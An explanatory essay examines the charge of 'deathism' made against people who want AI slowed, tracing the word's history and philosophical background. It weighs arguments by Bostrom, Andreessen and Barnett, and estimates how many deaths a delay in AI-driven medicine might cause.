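# The charge of deathism against AI-risk advocates, and how to judge it

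## What "deathism" means and how it came into the AI debate

Deathism is the view that death from ageing is acceptable, or even good. Hardly anybody calls themselves a deathist. Supporters of life extension, who want medicine to slow, stop or reverse ageing, use the word, mostly as an insult, for people who don't share that aim.

People have since applied the insult to AI-risk advocates, meaning those who think advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity and therefore want companies and governments to slow it, stop it or attach conditions to it. Accelerationists, who want advanced AI as fast as possible or nearly so, argue among other things that slower AI means slower cures, and that anyone who asks for a delay is therefore asking other people to die waiting.

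### Where the word comes from

The earliest uses that are easy to find come from the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts formed around 1990 who wanted to overcome human limits, including death. Max More (2001), the philosopher who led them, compiled a lexicon of the movement's coinages. It defines deathism as any outlook that "glorifies or accepts death" and rejects or despises immortality. The surviving copy is an email from December 2001, in which More recalls that the list first appeared almost ten years earlier. Another entry, dated 1990, is for "ephemeralists", people who reject immortalist technology, and attributes their attitude to "deathist thinking". That date may apply only to the word "ephemeralist" and not to the wording of the definition, so the early 1990s is only a reasonable guess for the origin of "deathism".

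Outsiders picked up the word later. The earliest citation for *deathist* on Word Spy, a site that tracks new words, is from a passage about the Extropians in Douglas Groothuis's 1997 book *The Soul in Cyberspace*. Wiktionary's entry for *deathism* quotes the writer Bart Kosko, who in 1999 called religions its "purest offspring". Even inside the life-extension movement the word seems to have spread slowly. In *Deconstructing Deathism, an Essay* (2013), the Fight Aging! blogger could not remember where it first turned up and noted that the site had seldom used it before 2007. By the 2010s it was common enough to feature in a story told by the astronomer Martin Rees, which Word Spy also records. Rees said that some Californian cryonics enthusiasts, who freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them, called him a deathist when he told them an English churchyard was a better place to end up than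 a Californian refrigerator.

People define the word differently. More's definition is about values and covers both those who glorify death and those who merely accept it. Word Spy's is about prediction and describes a deathist as someone prejudiced against the belief that science will one day overcome death. A person could strongly doubt that science will do so and still think death is dreadful. A book review in The Spectator Australia uses the word for anyone who thinks research to end ageing should not go ahead.

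More's version also covers a great many people. Ingemar Patrick Linden observes in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death* that people commonly accept death after a full life and object only when it comes too early. If accepting death is enough to make someone a deathist, then most people are deathists, and calling someone one conveys very little about them.

The life-extension blog Fight Aging! acknowledges in *Is "Deathism" a Useful Term?* (2013) that words of this kind take on a scornful tone, and grants that people who actually want to age and die have a legitimate view. The post repeats another blog's distinction between people who try to make peace with a death they think inevitable and people who work to stop life-extension research. The proposal is to argue with the first group and reserve the label for the second, as a warning to bystanders.

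The same 2013 post argues that delaying rejuvenation medicine by two years would lead to more deaths than the highest estimate for the Second World War. The blogger blamed the US Food and Drug Administration, saying its rules held up new treatments for decades. So people were already counting the lives lost to a delay, and blaming whoever caused it, before they used the same argument against AI-risk advocates.

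### The Dragon-Tyrant

The best-known illustration of the idea is *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002), a fairy tale by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. A dragon eats ten thousand people a day, rising to a hundred thousand by the end. Everyone has long since given up fighting it. The king runs a railway to deliver the victims on time, and learned men explain that the dragon's stomach is the natural end of a human life. Then engineers work out how to build a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. At a public hearing, the king's adviser on morality speaks eloquently against the project, but the crowd sides with a small boy who cries that the dragon is bad and he wants his granny back. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks in a broken voice why they started so late.

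In Bostrom's fable, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2005, the dragon stands for ageing. The moral at the end is that stories teaching people to accept ageing were harmless consolation while nobody could do anything about it, but now that there are research directions to follow, these "deathist" stories have become "fatal barriers to urgently needed action". Bostrom argues that if a cure arrived in 25 years instead of 24, the number of people who would die because of the delay would exceed the population of Canada. But he wants more years of health, since extra years of sickness at the end of life would be pointless, and he concedes that scientists disagreed about how long a cure would take and whether it was possible.

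A scene near the end of this story supports caution, though an accelerationist could easily use the story to argue for speed. A week before the launch date, the chief scientist tells the king that the missile is ready. Launching that night would save 700,000 people, but if the missile misses, the builders will need about four years to make another. The king thinks for almost an hour and then sends her back to check everything again.

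If the king's missile misses, the dragon will kill about 146 million people over four more years, so waiting a week saves lives on balance if the extra checks lower the chance of a miss by half a percentage point. The king lets 700,000 people die during that week for the sake of safety, and Bostrom doesn't include this in his list of the king's mistakes. The king wants the dragon dead as much as anybody does, so choosing a delay during which people die can't be enough to make someone a deathist. The scene is an imperfect guide to AI, because a kingdom that misses can try again, whereas the failure that AI-risk advocates fear would leave nobody to make a second attempt.

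### Is death bad for the one who dies?

Behind the name-calling is an old philosophical question, and three writers have shaped the modern version of it.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) argues that death harms us by depriving us of the good life we would otherwise have had. Nagel is answering Epicurus, who held that death can't harm us because it hasn't come while we exist, and we no longer exist once it has. Nagel replies that a loss doesn't have to hurt to be a harm. He imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the state of a contented infant, and he considers this a terrible misfortune for the victim even though the victim doesn't mind.

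On Nagel's account, the harm of dying is the good life one misses, so its size depends on how much good life was available, which matters a good deal for the AI dispute. Someone who dies at 85 in a world without a cure for ageing loses perhaps a few years, most of them frail. If a cure were five years away, the same person would lose decades at least. Nagel's view suits people who use "deathist" as an insult, because nothing in it makes death at a normal age acceptable.

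Bernard Williams agreed with Nagel that death is usually an evil, but still thought it would be bad to live for ever. His 1973 essay starts from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who is 342 years old and, thanks to an elixir, has been 42 for three centuries. Everything that could happen to someone of her character has happened to her. She has grown cold and indifferent, and she declines another dose and dies. Williams explains her case through what he calls categorical desires, the projects and attachments that give a person a reason to go on living. (A wish for a painless old age doesn't count, since it is only about how one would like life to go if one is still alive.) Williams thinks that over an endless life, either your character stays much the same and those desires must wear out, or it changes so much that it's hard to see why the survivor's future should matter to you.

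This doesn't seem to count much against curing ageing. Williams argues against a life without end, and a person who no longer ages can still die, by accident or by choice, as Elina does. Someone can therefore accept every step of his argument and still want another two hundred years. People on both sides tend to confuse ending ageing with living forever. *Considerable Life Extension versus Immortality* points out that the bioethicist John Harris uses "immortality" for everything from fairly modest life extension to infinite survival.

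Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics in the early 2000s, comes closest to defending what the insult describes. He argues that a limited lifespan is good for us because it makes us take our days seriously, commit ourselves to things and make room for children. He also thinks courage and self-sacrifice are noble because we have a life to lose. Harris replies to this last point that people who don't age would still be vulnerable, and could still give their lives if they had to. Kass's other claims are harder to settle because they depend on what people would do with far more time, which nobody has had.

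Bostrom is less patient and calls such rhetoric a smoke screen. The adviser's speech in his fable borrows phrases, mostly verbatim, from contemporary writers, and he cites Kass as the example. The satire is good, but it doesn't quite refute Kass, who claims that mortality adds something to our lives. The fable assumes he is wrong by representing death as a dragon, an outside killer that adds nothing to anyone's life.

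### What AI has to do with it

When Bostrom wrote the fable, the missile stood for decades of work in biology. AI offers another way to defeat ageing. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including medical research. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that such a system could devise cures for all diseases, along with therapies that return old people to youthful vigour. An Alzheimer's patient, for instance, might regrow the neurons the disease had destroyed.

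If that's right, most of the dying would begin to stop roughly when superintelligence arrives safely, and each day of delay would mean more deaths. Bostrom's figure is 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. It counts deaths from all causes, including some that no medicine would prevent, so it is better read as an upper limit on the deaths from a day's delay than as an estimate of them.

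Bostrom is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two AI-risk advocates who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and whose book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same line to argue against a pause. Some writers on AI risk compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, because that patient is dying anyway. In his paper's model, going ahead with superintelligence is the better choice even at some alarmingly high levels of risk.

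The catastrophe probability, which people in the field often write as P(doom), is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Those who think it too high to accept have asked for either a pause or pacing. A pause is a halt, for a fixed or open-ended time, in building or releasing more capable AI. Pacing is milder and lets capabilities keep growing, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The difference matters when counting deaths, because AI can go on producing medicines while its development is paced.

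The judgment also depends on whose lives are counted. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this dispute means the people alive now. An impersonal view also counts possible future people, including those who will exist only if we act in a certain way. Human extinction would mean the loss of about eight billion lives on the first view. On the second, it would also mean the loss of every generation that might have followed, and a few years of delay can seem very minor by comparison. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his paper and leaves the impersonal one for later work, so his conclusions are about what is good for people alive now.

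For years, the people asking for slower AI were mostly outsiders to the companies building it. That changed on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that this was necessary, as Mike Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026). In the same essay, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

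## The accusation, who makes it, and the four claims inside it

The best-known version of the charge predates the calls for pacing and is harsher than the word "deathist". On 16 October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long list of his beliefs about technology and markets. One of them, as Fortune (2023) reported, is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He adds that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that was "prevented from existing".

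Andreessen calls the deaths themselves murder without saying who committed it. 404 Media summarised him as saying that AI regulation is a form of murder, which is a fair guess at what he meant. But he used the word "deceleration", and a company can decelerate without being legally required to.

The 404 Media writer also accused Andreessen of fighting a straw man, and the next day a writer in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. That was a better question in 2023 than it is now, because some people now ask for a general slowdown. If the cures come from the same general-purpose systems, as Bostrom expects, then slowing those systems slows the cures, even if nobody intends that. The Fortune writer also asked about the lives that AI might end, which Andreessen doesn't address in his two sentences. His firm hasn't disowned the manifesto, and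 on 1 January 2026 it reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast episode in which the two men took listeners' questions about it.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who opposes a pause, makes a more careful accusation directly to the people he is accusing. Much of it is in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate how to do the most good. Some readers there thought Barnett was too relaxed about human extinction. He answered that the death of every human being would be a devastating tragedy, and that strong advocates of a pause were the ones who "can appear to undervalue the lives of humans". He added that he knew they didn't see themselves that way.

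His evidence is what they have told him. Many pause advocates, he reports, have agreed that a pause could well be worth it even if billions of people died early because they missed the medicine that AI would have brought. Barnett doesn't number his steps, but the argument seems to go like this:

1. Advanced AI would speed up medicine enough to save a great many people who are alive now.
2. A pause would hold that medicine back, and many of those people would die waiting.
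3. Many pause advocates say a pause could be worth it even if billions died waiting.
4. People alive now would not get enough safety from a pause to justify such a price.
5. So the advocates must mainly be protecting something else, namely the chance for future people to exist.
6. Therefore their concern is not rooted in the worth of the people alive today, and they give those people too little weight.

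Step 3 is Barnett's own report of his conversations, and he asked an extreme question. At Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, a pause would have to last about 32 years for two billion people to die during it. Someone could also say yes purely to save people who are already alive. If an advocate thinks that superintelligence built now has a 90% chance of killing everyone, and that a long pause would reduce the chance to 10%, then building now would kill, on average, 7.2 billion of the eight billion people alive. Waiting would kill the two billion who die during the pause plus a tenth of the other six billion, or 2.6 billion.

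Much of the argument therefore depends on step 4, and Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. In an exchange under his 2025 essay on utilitarianism and delay, he supposed a 2% chance of catastrophe and a ten-year pause that would halve it. He put background mortality at about 68 million deaths a year and assumed that AI medicine could have prevented all of them. The pause would then lead to about 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of everybody alive, while lowering the risk by one percentage point. Barnett pointed out that the toll would be higher than that of both world wars, the Mongol conquests and several of the worst civil wars in Chinese history combined.

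The person he was arguing with agreed that if future people counted for nothing, a pause that lowered the risk by less than about one percentage point a year would not be worthwhile, but expected a pause to do notably better. If ten years took ten points off the risk, the pause would save more of the people now alive than would die because of the delay. On these terms, the two disagree about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, and neither has to think the other cares too little about the living.

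Barnett has better evidence against a different group. He says many people have told him that acceleration would be wrong even if the risk were low, because so many people might live in the future. A high estimate of the risk can't explain that position, since its holders would keep it even if the risk were low. And some defenders of caution grant that if only the present generation mattered, building advanced AI would probably be its best hope of avoiding death from old age. Barnett calls it a ghastly moral stance to treat living people as a rounding error. People do hold the view he is attacking, but whether it is ghastly depends on how much possible people should count.

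### A taboo?

When Bostrom's 2026 paper appeared on LessWrong, Barnett welcomed it and predicted that the site's readers would not. He wrote that Bostrom had broken a major taboo in the community by pointing out that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people, including the readers' own parents. One reader called this a straw man, saying that plenty of people on the site live in dread of AI killing them and their children, and that it would be a huge mistake to think they spend their days worrying about the far future.

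"Taboo" is probably too strong. People make the argument on LessWrong, under their own names or pseudonyms, and get replies, though they may not be popular for it. A post by wolajacy arguing against a pause, dated 30 November 2026, received a score of 10 and seven comments in its first days. *Live disagreements with people around me*, a post on the other side by Katja Grace (2026) from earlier that month, had reached 398. The comparison is rough because Grace's post had been up for nearly three weeks longer, but a low score is about what one would expect for an argument that most readers think is wrong.

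### "If no one builds it, everyone dies"

The slogan in wolajacy's post was already in circulation. By June 2026, Decker had argued in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we are all going to die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the only plausible way to avoid this is to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can. He concludes that we should worry less about extinction, though he grants that some amount of safety is good.

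In the November post, wolajacy also argues that a pause would lead to an AI "winter", a long period with little money or progress. On this account, AI is driven forward by the slow, steady improvement of computer chips and by a huge rise in investment, which is fast but depends on market confidence. A pause would break the momentum and scare investors away, leaving only the chips to keep improving. Never getting superintelligence at all, wolajacy writes, would be "a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk".

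If this is right, it changes the count of deaths a great deal, because a pause planned for two years might last twenty or more. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put it out in case they can never get warm again. The comparison doesn't quite answer wolajacy's point, because someone who is cold can light another fire whenever they like, whereas wolajacy claims that the money would be hard to raise a second time. Still, a technology able to cure ageing would presumably attract investors again eventually, and wolajacy's argument depends on that taking a very long time.

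Both Decker and wolajacy are arguing with people who would stop AI or hold it back for a long time. The charge fits proposals to pace AI less well. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to use those tools. One of the comments printed with the statement lists curing diseases among the benefits to come. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post on the blog thezvi, collects reactions to the statement. In one, Dean Ball, a signer, says that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than today. Another person complained about impatience, a far milder charge than murder, joking that you can't tell children on 19 December, with the presents already under the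 tree, to wait until February.

Amodei went further in September and said that companies must slow down, though he too expects progress to keep seeming fast. Anyone accusing him of causing deaths would have to compare his slower path with a faster one that nobody has yet taken. If the faster path would have ended well, some patients would still die because of the delay, but fewer than under a pause. Wolajacy's winter also looks less likely when capabilities, and presumably funding, keep growing.

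### Four different claims

Andreessen, Barnett and the people who simply say "deathist" are making different accusations, though each tends to borrow force from the others. There are at least four claims in the mixture:

- Causal: delaying AI causes deaths that faster AI would have prevented.
- Weighing: AI-risk advocates give those deaths too little weight.
- Attitude: AI-risk advocates do not mind people dying.
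- Responsibility: delaying AI is a kind of killing.

The causal claim is about medicine and technology, not anyone's character. Establishing it requires good reasons to think that AI will produce cures, an estimate of when they would reach patients, and some idea of how far a given delay would push that date back. It also matters whether companies could keep building medical AI during the delay. An advocate of delay can accept all of this, much as the king in Bostrom's fable accepted the cost of his extra week, so the claim can be true even of someone who has properly weighed the deaths.

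Evidence for the weighing claim has to be about the trades that advocates are willing to make. One test is whether their answer changes with the numbers. Would they want a shorter delay if the cures would save twice as many people each year? Would they drop the delay if the probability of catastrophe fell to one in a thousand? Someone whose answer stays the same whatever the figures is giving the deaths no weight. A single remark is rarely enough to show this. Grace, for instance, writes that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". An accuser could quote this, since over-regulation might lead to tens of millions of deaths. But 62 million people, a full year's deaths, are less than a hundredth of the eight billion who would die in a catastrophe. Whether "minuscule" is fair depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much a year's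 delay would lower the odds, and an accuser would have to ask her what she believes about both.

Even a complete set of answers wouldn't settle the charge, because "too little" has to be measured against a standard. A very long delay might be right on an impersonal view and a terrible mistake on a person-affecting one. Anyone judging the charge has to say which view they are using before they can uphold it.

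Weighing the risks and benefits of AI badly doesn't show a bad attitude toward death. A health minister who spends the budget on the wrong disease may still grieve for every patient. An advocate might overestimate the probability of catastrophe, underestimate what AI could do for medicine, or care so much about future generations that they neglect the present one. These could all be serious errors, but a person who hates death could make any of them.

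The attitude claim needs evidence about what people think of death when AI isn't involved. Suppose a laboratory announced a safe cure for ageing that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Someone who minds death would be delighted, while a deathist in Max More's sense would be indifferent or perhaps a little sorry. Some prominent advocates have more or less indicated how they would react. Yudkowsky says in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. A few public figures can't speak for everyone who wants AI slowed, and some of those people may well think that people ought to die after a reasonably long life. But anyone who says that AI-risk advocates in general don't mind death has to explain these cases.

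An advocate who really didn't mind death wouldn't necessarily be killing anybody. A retired schoolteacher who thinks ninety years is enough, and who has no influence over AI policy, has killed no one. Conversely, an official who hates death but signs a worldwide AI ban might deserve serious blame if the ban did no good and AI would have produced the promised cures.

Establishing responsibility requires both facts and a moral principle. The facts are who blocked what, how they did it, and what they knew at the time. The principle is that blocking a rescue counts as killing, which mortality data can't establish. Barnett and another LessWrong reader argued about such a principle in the comments on Bostrom's paper. The reader said you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but you wouldn't sue a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Barnett replied that someone who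 stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head has surely harmed the patient, and he thinks a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine does much the same. A person who merely declines to help is in a different position.

Barnett's distinction is sensible and narrows the charge. An AI company that chooses to slow its own work looks more like the retiring scientist than the man with the gun. A government that enforces a pause looks more like the gunman, except that here the operation might also kill everyone else in the hospital. Bostrom is careful to write of the "cost" of delay rather than its "harm". People can decide to accept a cost, and calling delay a cost doesn't accuse anyone.

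### Andreessen's sentences, claim by claim

Andreessen's two sentences state the causal claim in full, that any deceleration of AI will cost lives. This is stronger than it needs to be, because "any" covers an afternoon's delay, or a delay to AI that writes advertising, as well as a ten-year halt to all AI. "Cost lives" also counts the deaths a delay causes but not the deaths it prevents. A delay that led to a million deaths but prevented a catastrophe that would have killed far more people would still have "cost lives" in his sense.

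Andreessen says little in these lines about how anyone weighed the deaths. To accuse someone of giving them too little weight, he would have to mention what they were weighed against, and he doesn't. He also doesn't say how anyone feels about people dying. Readers who think he has called AI-risk advocates indifferent to death have inferred it themselves, which is easy to do because most people assume that murderers don't much mind their victims dying.

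Andreessen's second sentence moves straight from the deaths to responsibility for them, without giving a principle that connects the two. Without one, his wording would cover an investor who funded a games company instead of a medical AI start-up that wanted the money, at least if withholding money counts as preventing something from existing. Barnett's rule about force would excuse the investor, but it would also excuse every company that slowed down voluntarily, whereas Andreessen's charge covers "any deceleration". The word "murder" is also a problem, because it normally means that the killer intended someone to die. People who want AI slowed expect some patients to die sooner than they otherwise might have, but those deaths are not their aim, and they would be pleased if the same delay harmed nobody. A critic could still call the result reckless, but that is a serious accusation and would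 need an argument about the risks.

### The usual mistake

People who use "deathist" as an insult in this dispute mostly make the same mistake of proving the causal claim and then merely asserting the attitude claim. They multiply the 62 million people who die every year by the length of the proposed pause, and conclude that anyone who wants the pause must be fine with all those deaths. The total may be a fair upper limit on the deaths a pause would cause, but it doesn't show how the pause's supporters feel about them. By the same reasoning, anyone who asks for a five-year trial of a new heart drug must be fine with patients dying, since if the drug works, some will die while doctors test it. Most people would correctly think that the trial's designers were worried the drug might kill, even if five years turned out to be far too long.

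"Deathism" usually means an attitude, so only evidence about attitudes can show that it applies. This is easy to miss because the word sounds like a name for whatever causes deaths. Barnett mostly avoids this mistake. He tries to infer what advocates value from the trades they say they would accept, which is at least the right sort of evidence, and he allows that they would describe themselves differently.

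Advocates of delay can make the same mistake in reverse when they answer the charge that delay would cause deaths by saying that they love life and want the cures as much as anyone. Yudkowsky spent several years as an accelerationist, and Amodei has written about his father's death. Those are good reasons to doubt that either man is indifferent to death, but they aren't evidence of how many patients would die during a year's delay or whether the delay would be worth it.

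## Counting the deaths a delay would cause

People who count the deaths from slower AI all start from roughly the same total. Bostrom uses 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The Planned Obsolescence blogger, who thinks companies should build powerful AI a lot more slowly, uses 150,000 a day and grants that sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of them. But a delay causes a death only if, without it, AI would have produced a treatment for whatever killed the person and the treatment would have reached them in time to save them.

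That gives a chain of four numbers to multiply:

*deaths caused by a delay = yearly deaths from a cause × share that AI would have made preventable × share of those patients the treatment would have reached × years by which the delay really postpones the treatment*

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and AI will lead to a drug that saves 40% of the patients who take it. If half of all patients would get the drug, and a one-year pause in AI would delay it by six months, the pause would cause 1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100,000 deaths.

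Most of the deaths a pause causes happen after it ends. If companies pause in 2027 and a drug reaches hospitals in the middle of 2035 instead of at the start, the people who die because of the pause die in 2035. Someone who dies in 2027 of the disease it treats would have died even without the pause, since the drug wasn't coming that year.

New treatments usually spread gradually, which spreads the deaths from a delay over more years without reducing their number. A model by Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) helps to show this. *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer* projects 30.7 million cancer deaths in the United States between 2030 and 2064, or about 877,000 a year on average, and then considers a hypothetical programme that reduces cancer deaths to zero in a straight line over the 2030s. If the whole programme started a year late, the number of deaths it prevented in each year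 of the decline would fall by a tenth of the deaths expected without it. Over ten years, that adds up to about one full year's cancer deaths.

### A one-year delay, worked three ways

The table applies the formula to all causes of death together, using average shares.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Share AI would make preventable | 91% | 50% | 10% |
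| Share of those patients reached | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| Real postponement | 1 year | 6 months | 0.1 year (about 5 weeks) |
| Deaths caused by the delay | about 56 million | about 7.8 million | about 155,000 |

The high column follows Bostrom's model, in which a successful superintelligence lowers everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about one in 1,400 a year. At that rate, about 5.7 million of the world's eight billion people would still die each year, so the share is 91%, not 100%. The column also assumes that everyone gets the treatments and that the delay postpones every treatment by the full year.

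In the low column, AI helps with a tenth of deaths, and a quarter of those patients benefit. Only one treatment in ten depends on the AI systems that the delay holds back, so the average treatment is delayed by a tenth of a year. The middle column, which is not anyone's forecast, shows how much the total falls when someone is moderately doubtful about three things at once, since halving each of three numbers cuts their product to an eighth.

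The low answer is less than the number of people who die in a single day, and the high answer is more than 360 times as large. A death toll from delay therefore tells you very little unless these assumptions are stated with it. For example, Barnett's total of 680 million deaths for a ten-year pause falls to 85 million under the middle column's assumptions. That is still a terrible number, but all of these totals leave out the lives that a delay might save by making a catastrophe less likely.

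### How many deaths could AI prevent?

Amodei's belief that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years would justify a high estimate of the deaths a delay would cause. Planned Obsolescence argues similarly that if you expected human researchers to cure cancer by 2200, you should see a good chance of a cure within years of building AI that can do their work. This makes sense if a shortage of research labor is what's holding up a cure.

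Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, thinks it isn't. In the Center for Humane Technology interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says that by some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, while the number of new treatments regulators approve has stayed flat. She says there are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. She also argues that biology, unlike physics and mathematics, has no basic rules for an AI to work from, so success in those fields is weak evidence about cancer. She isn't neutral, since her institute organised the 2023 open letter asking for a pause, but the head of an AI company isn't neutral either.

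Javorsky's history is good evidence that more knowledge doesn't automatically lead to more treatments, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might choose much better experiments instead of just proposing more of them. Counting approvals also misses some of medicine's progress. Philipson and colleagues report that the US death rate from cancer fell from about 215 per 100,000 people around 1990 to about 142 in 2023. That drop of roughly a third in three decades is a real gain, but much slower than Amodei's timetable.

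Results from human trials are more modest so far. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that few AI-discovered drugs have reached this stage. They tend to do better than ordinary drugs in phase 1, the small first trials that mainly test safety, but the advantage may not last into later phases. One well-known candidate, Verge Genomics's drug for the nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial.

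Rentosertib has gone further. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to attack and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from finding the target to naming a candidate drug took roughly 18 months, and describes a first safety trial in 78 healthy people. The next trial, in China, had 71 patients. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that researchers randomly assigned them to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, on top of their usual medicines.

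The main sign of benefit was an increase in how much air patients could force out of their lungs after a deep breath. Those on 60 milligrams once a day gained 98.4 millilitres, while those on placebo lost 20.3, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. That is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and a 12-week trial of that size can't show whether anyone lives longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large kind that regulators normally want before approval. The same month, TechSpot's *An AI-developed drug appeared to make patients biologically younger* (2026) reported a possible effect on ageing. If confirmed, that effect would matter far more to this count than a lung drug, but a test that rates patients as younger doesn't show that they will live longer.

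Zasocitinib has had much larger trials, but it could prevent hardly any deaths because it treats psoriasis, a skin disease. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the pill with the help of Schrödinger's molecular-modelling software, and Takeda now owns it. Its phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026), and it beat a competitor's pill head to head, as Taylor reported in *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is expected to decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

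The biggest trial concerns diagnosis. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 on about 106,000 Swedish women who went for breast cancer screening. Radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists working without it found 73.8%. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The trial hasn't shown how many of the extra cancers caught at screening would have killed the woman if doctors had found them later, so one can't yet convert the 6.7-percentage-point gain into lives saved.

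### How many patients would get the treatment?

A cure can exist for years without reaching many of the people who need it. Doctors can cure hepatitis C with 8 to 12 weeks of pills, yet tens of thousands of Americans a year still progress towards cirrhosis, according to the New York Academy of Sciences' *AI That Actually Saves Lives*. The article expresses hope that AI will help find these patients, so AI might raise the share of patients a cure reaches as well as the previous number.

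Drugs for high blood pressure were also slow to reach patients. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer 1985) cites a survey from the early 1960s in which only 11.9% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control through treatment, though the drugs had been arriving since the 1950s. After a national education campaign in the early 1970s, surveys found 45% or more. For patients who started treatment only because of the campaign, approving the drug a year sooner would have made little difference.

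Both examples come from one of the richest countries. The 62 million deaths are spread over every country, and many countries would struggle to pay for a new drug or deliver it. Demand for a cure for ageing would be enormous, so it is still fair to assume that nearly everybody would get it eventually, but there may be a great many deaths before then that no change in the date of AI would prevent.

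### How far would a delay push treatments back?

Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take time to spread around the world. This gives only limited support for a delay. If a discovery comes a year late and the trials take eight years either way, patients still get the drug a year late.

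Slow trials reduce the number of deaths a delay would cause only if drugs are already waiting to be tested. Imagine that hospitals can test 100 new drugs a year and researchers already propose 200. If AI proposed no drugs for a year, the queue would be shorter, but hospitals would still test 100 drugs, though perhaps not the best 100. Javorsky describes a similar queue when she claims that there are more scientists than laboratory places for them. If she's right, the last number in the formula could be well below a year.

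The number of deaths also depends on which AI is delayed. Proposals to slow AI are mainly about frontier general models, the largest and most capable systems, which can do a wide range of tasks. None of the medical results above needed one. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* describes how Insilico Medicine used one specialised system to find rentosertib's target from data on gene activity and another to generate the molecule. Screening software learns from large collections of mammograms that radiologists have labelled. A pause that exempted such medical tools would not have affected any of this work.

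That is less reassuring than it sounds, because work on a drug that enters phase 3 in 2026 began years earlier, when general models could do much less. Rentosertib therefore doesn't show what today's models might discover. The Fulcrum reports that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year, and argues that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could help prevent deaths of this kind. But doctors and patients could keep using those models during a pause in building better ones, so the pause would cause only the deaths that a better model would have prevented and the existing ones could not.

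A delay could also push treatments back by more than its own length. If investors gave up on AI during a one-year pause, as wolajacy fears, treatments might come five or ten years late, and the last number in the formula would be five or ten. But under Amodei's kind of pacing, a year of slower progress should postpone treatments by less than a year.

Javorsky suggests that the race for superintelligence is holding medicine back. She puts spending on the race at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion for the US National Cancer Institute, and says that venture funding for biotech is at a ten-year low. Slowing the race might bring some cures forward if the money would otherwise have gone to medicine. But she would need evidence that investors who lost interest in data centres would fund cancer research instead.

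Someone who expects AI to keep producing better versions of today's medical tools should use numbers near the low column. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close, and that it could do things in biology that no tool has done so far, can reasonably use numbers well above the middle column. The clinical evidence doesn't yet show which of them is right.

### The invisible graveyard

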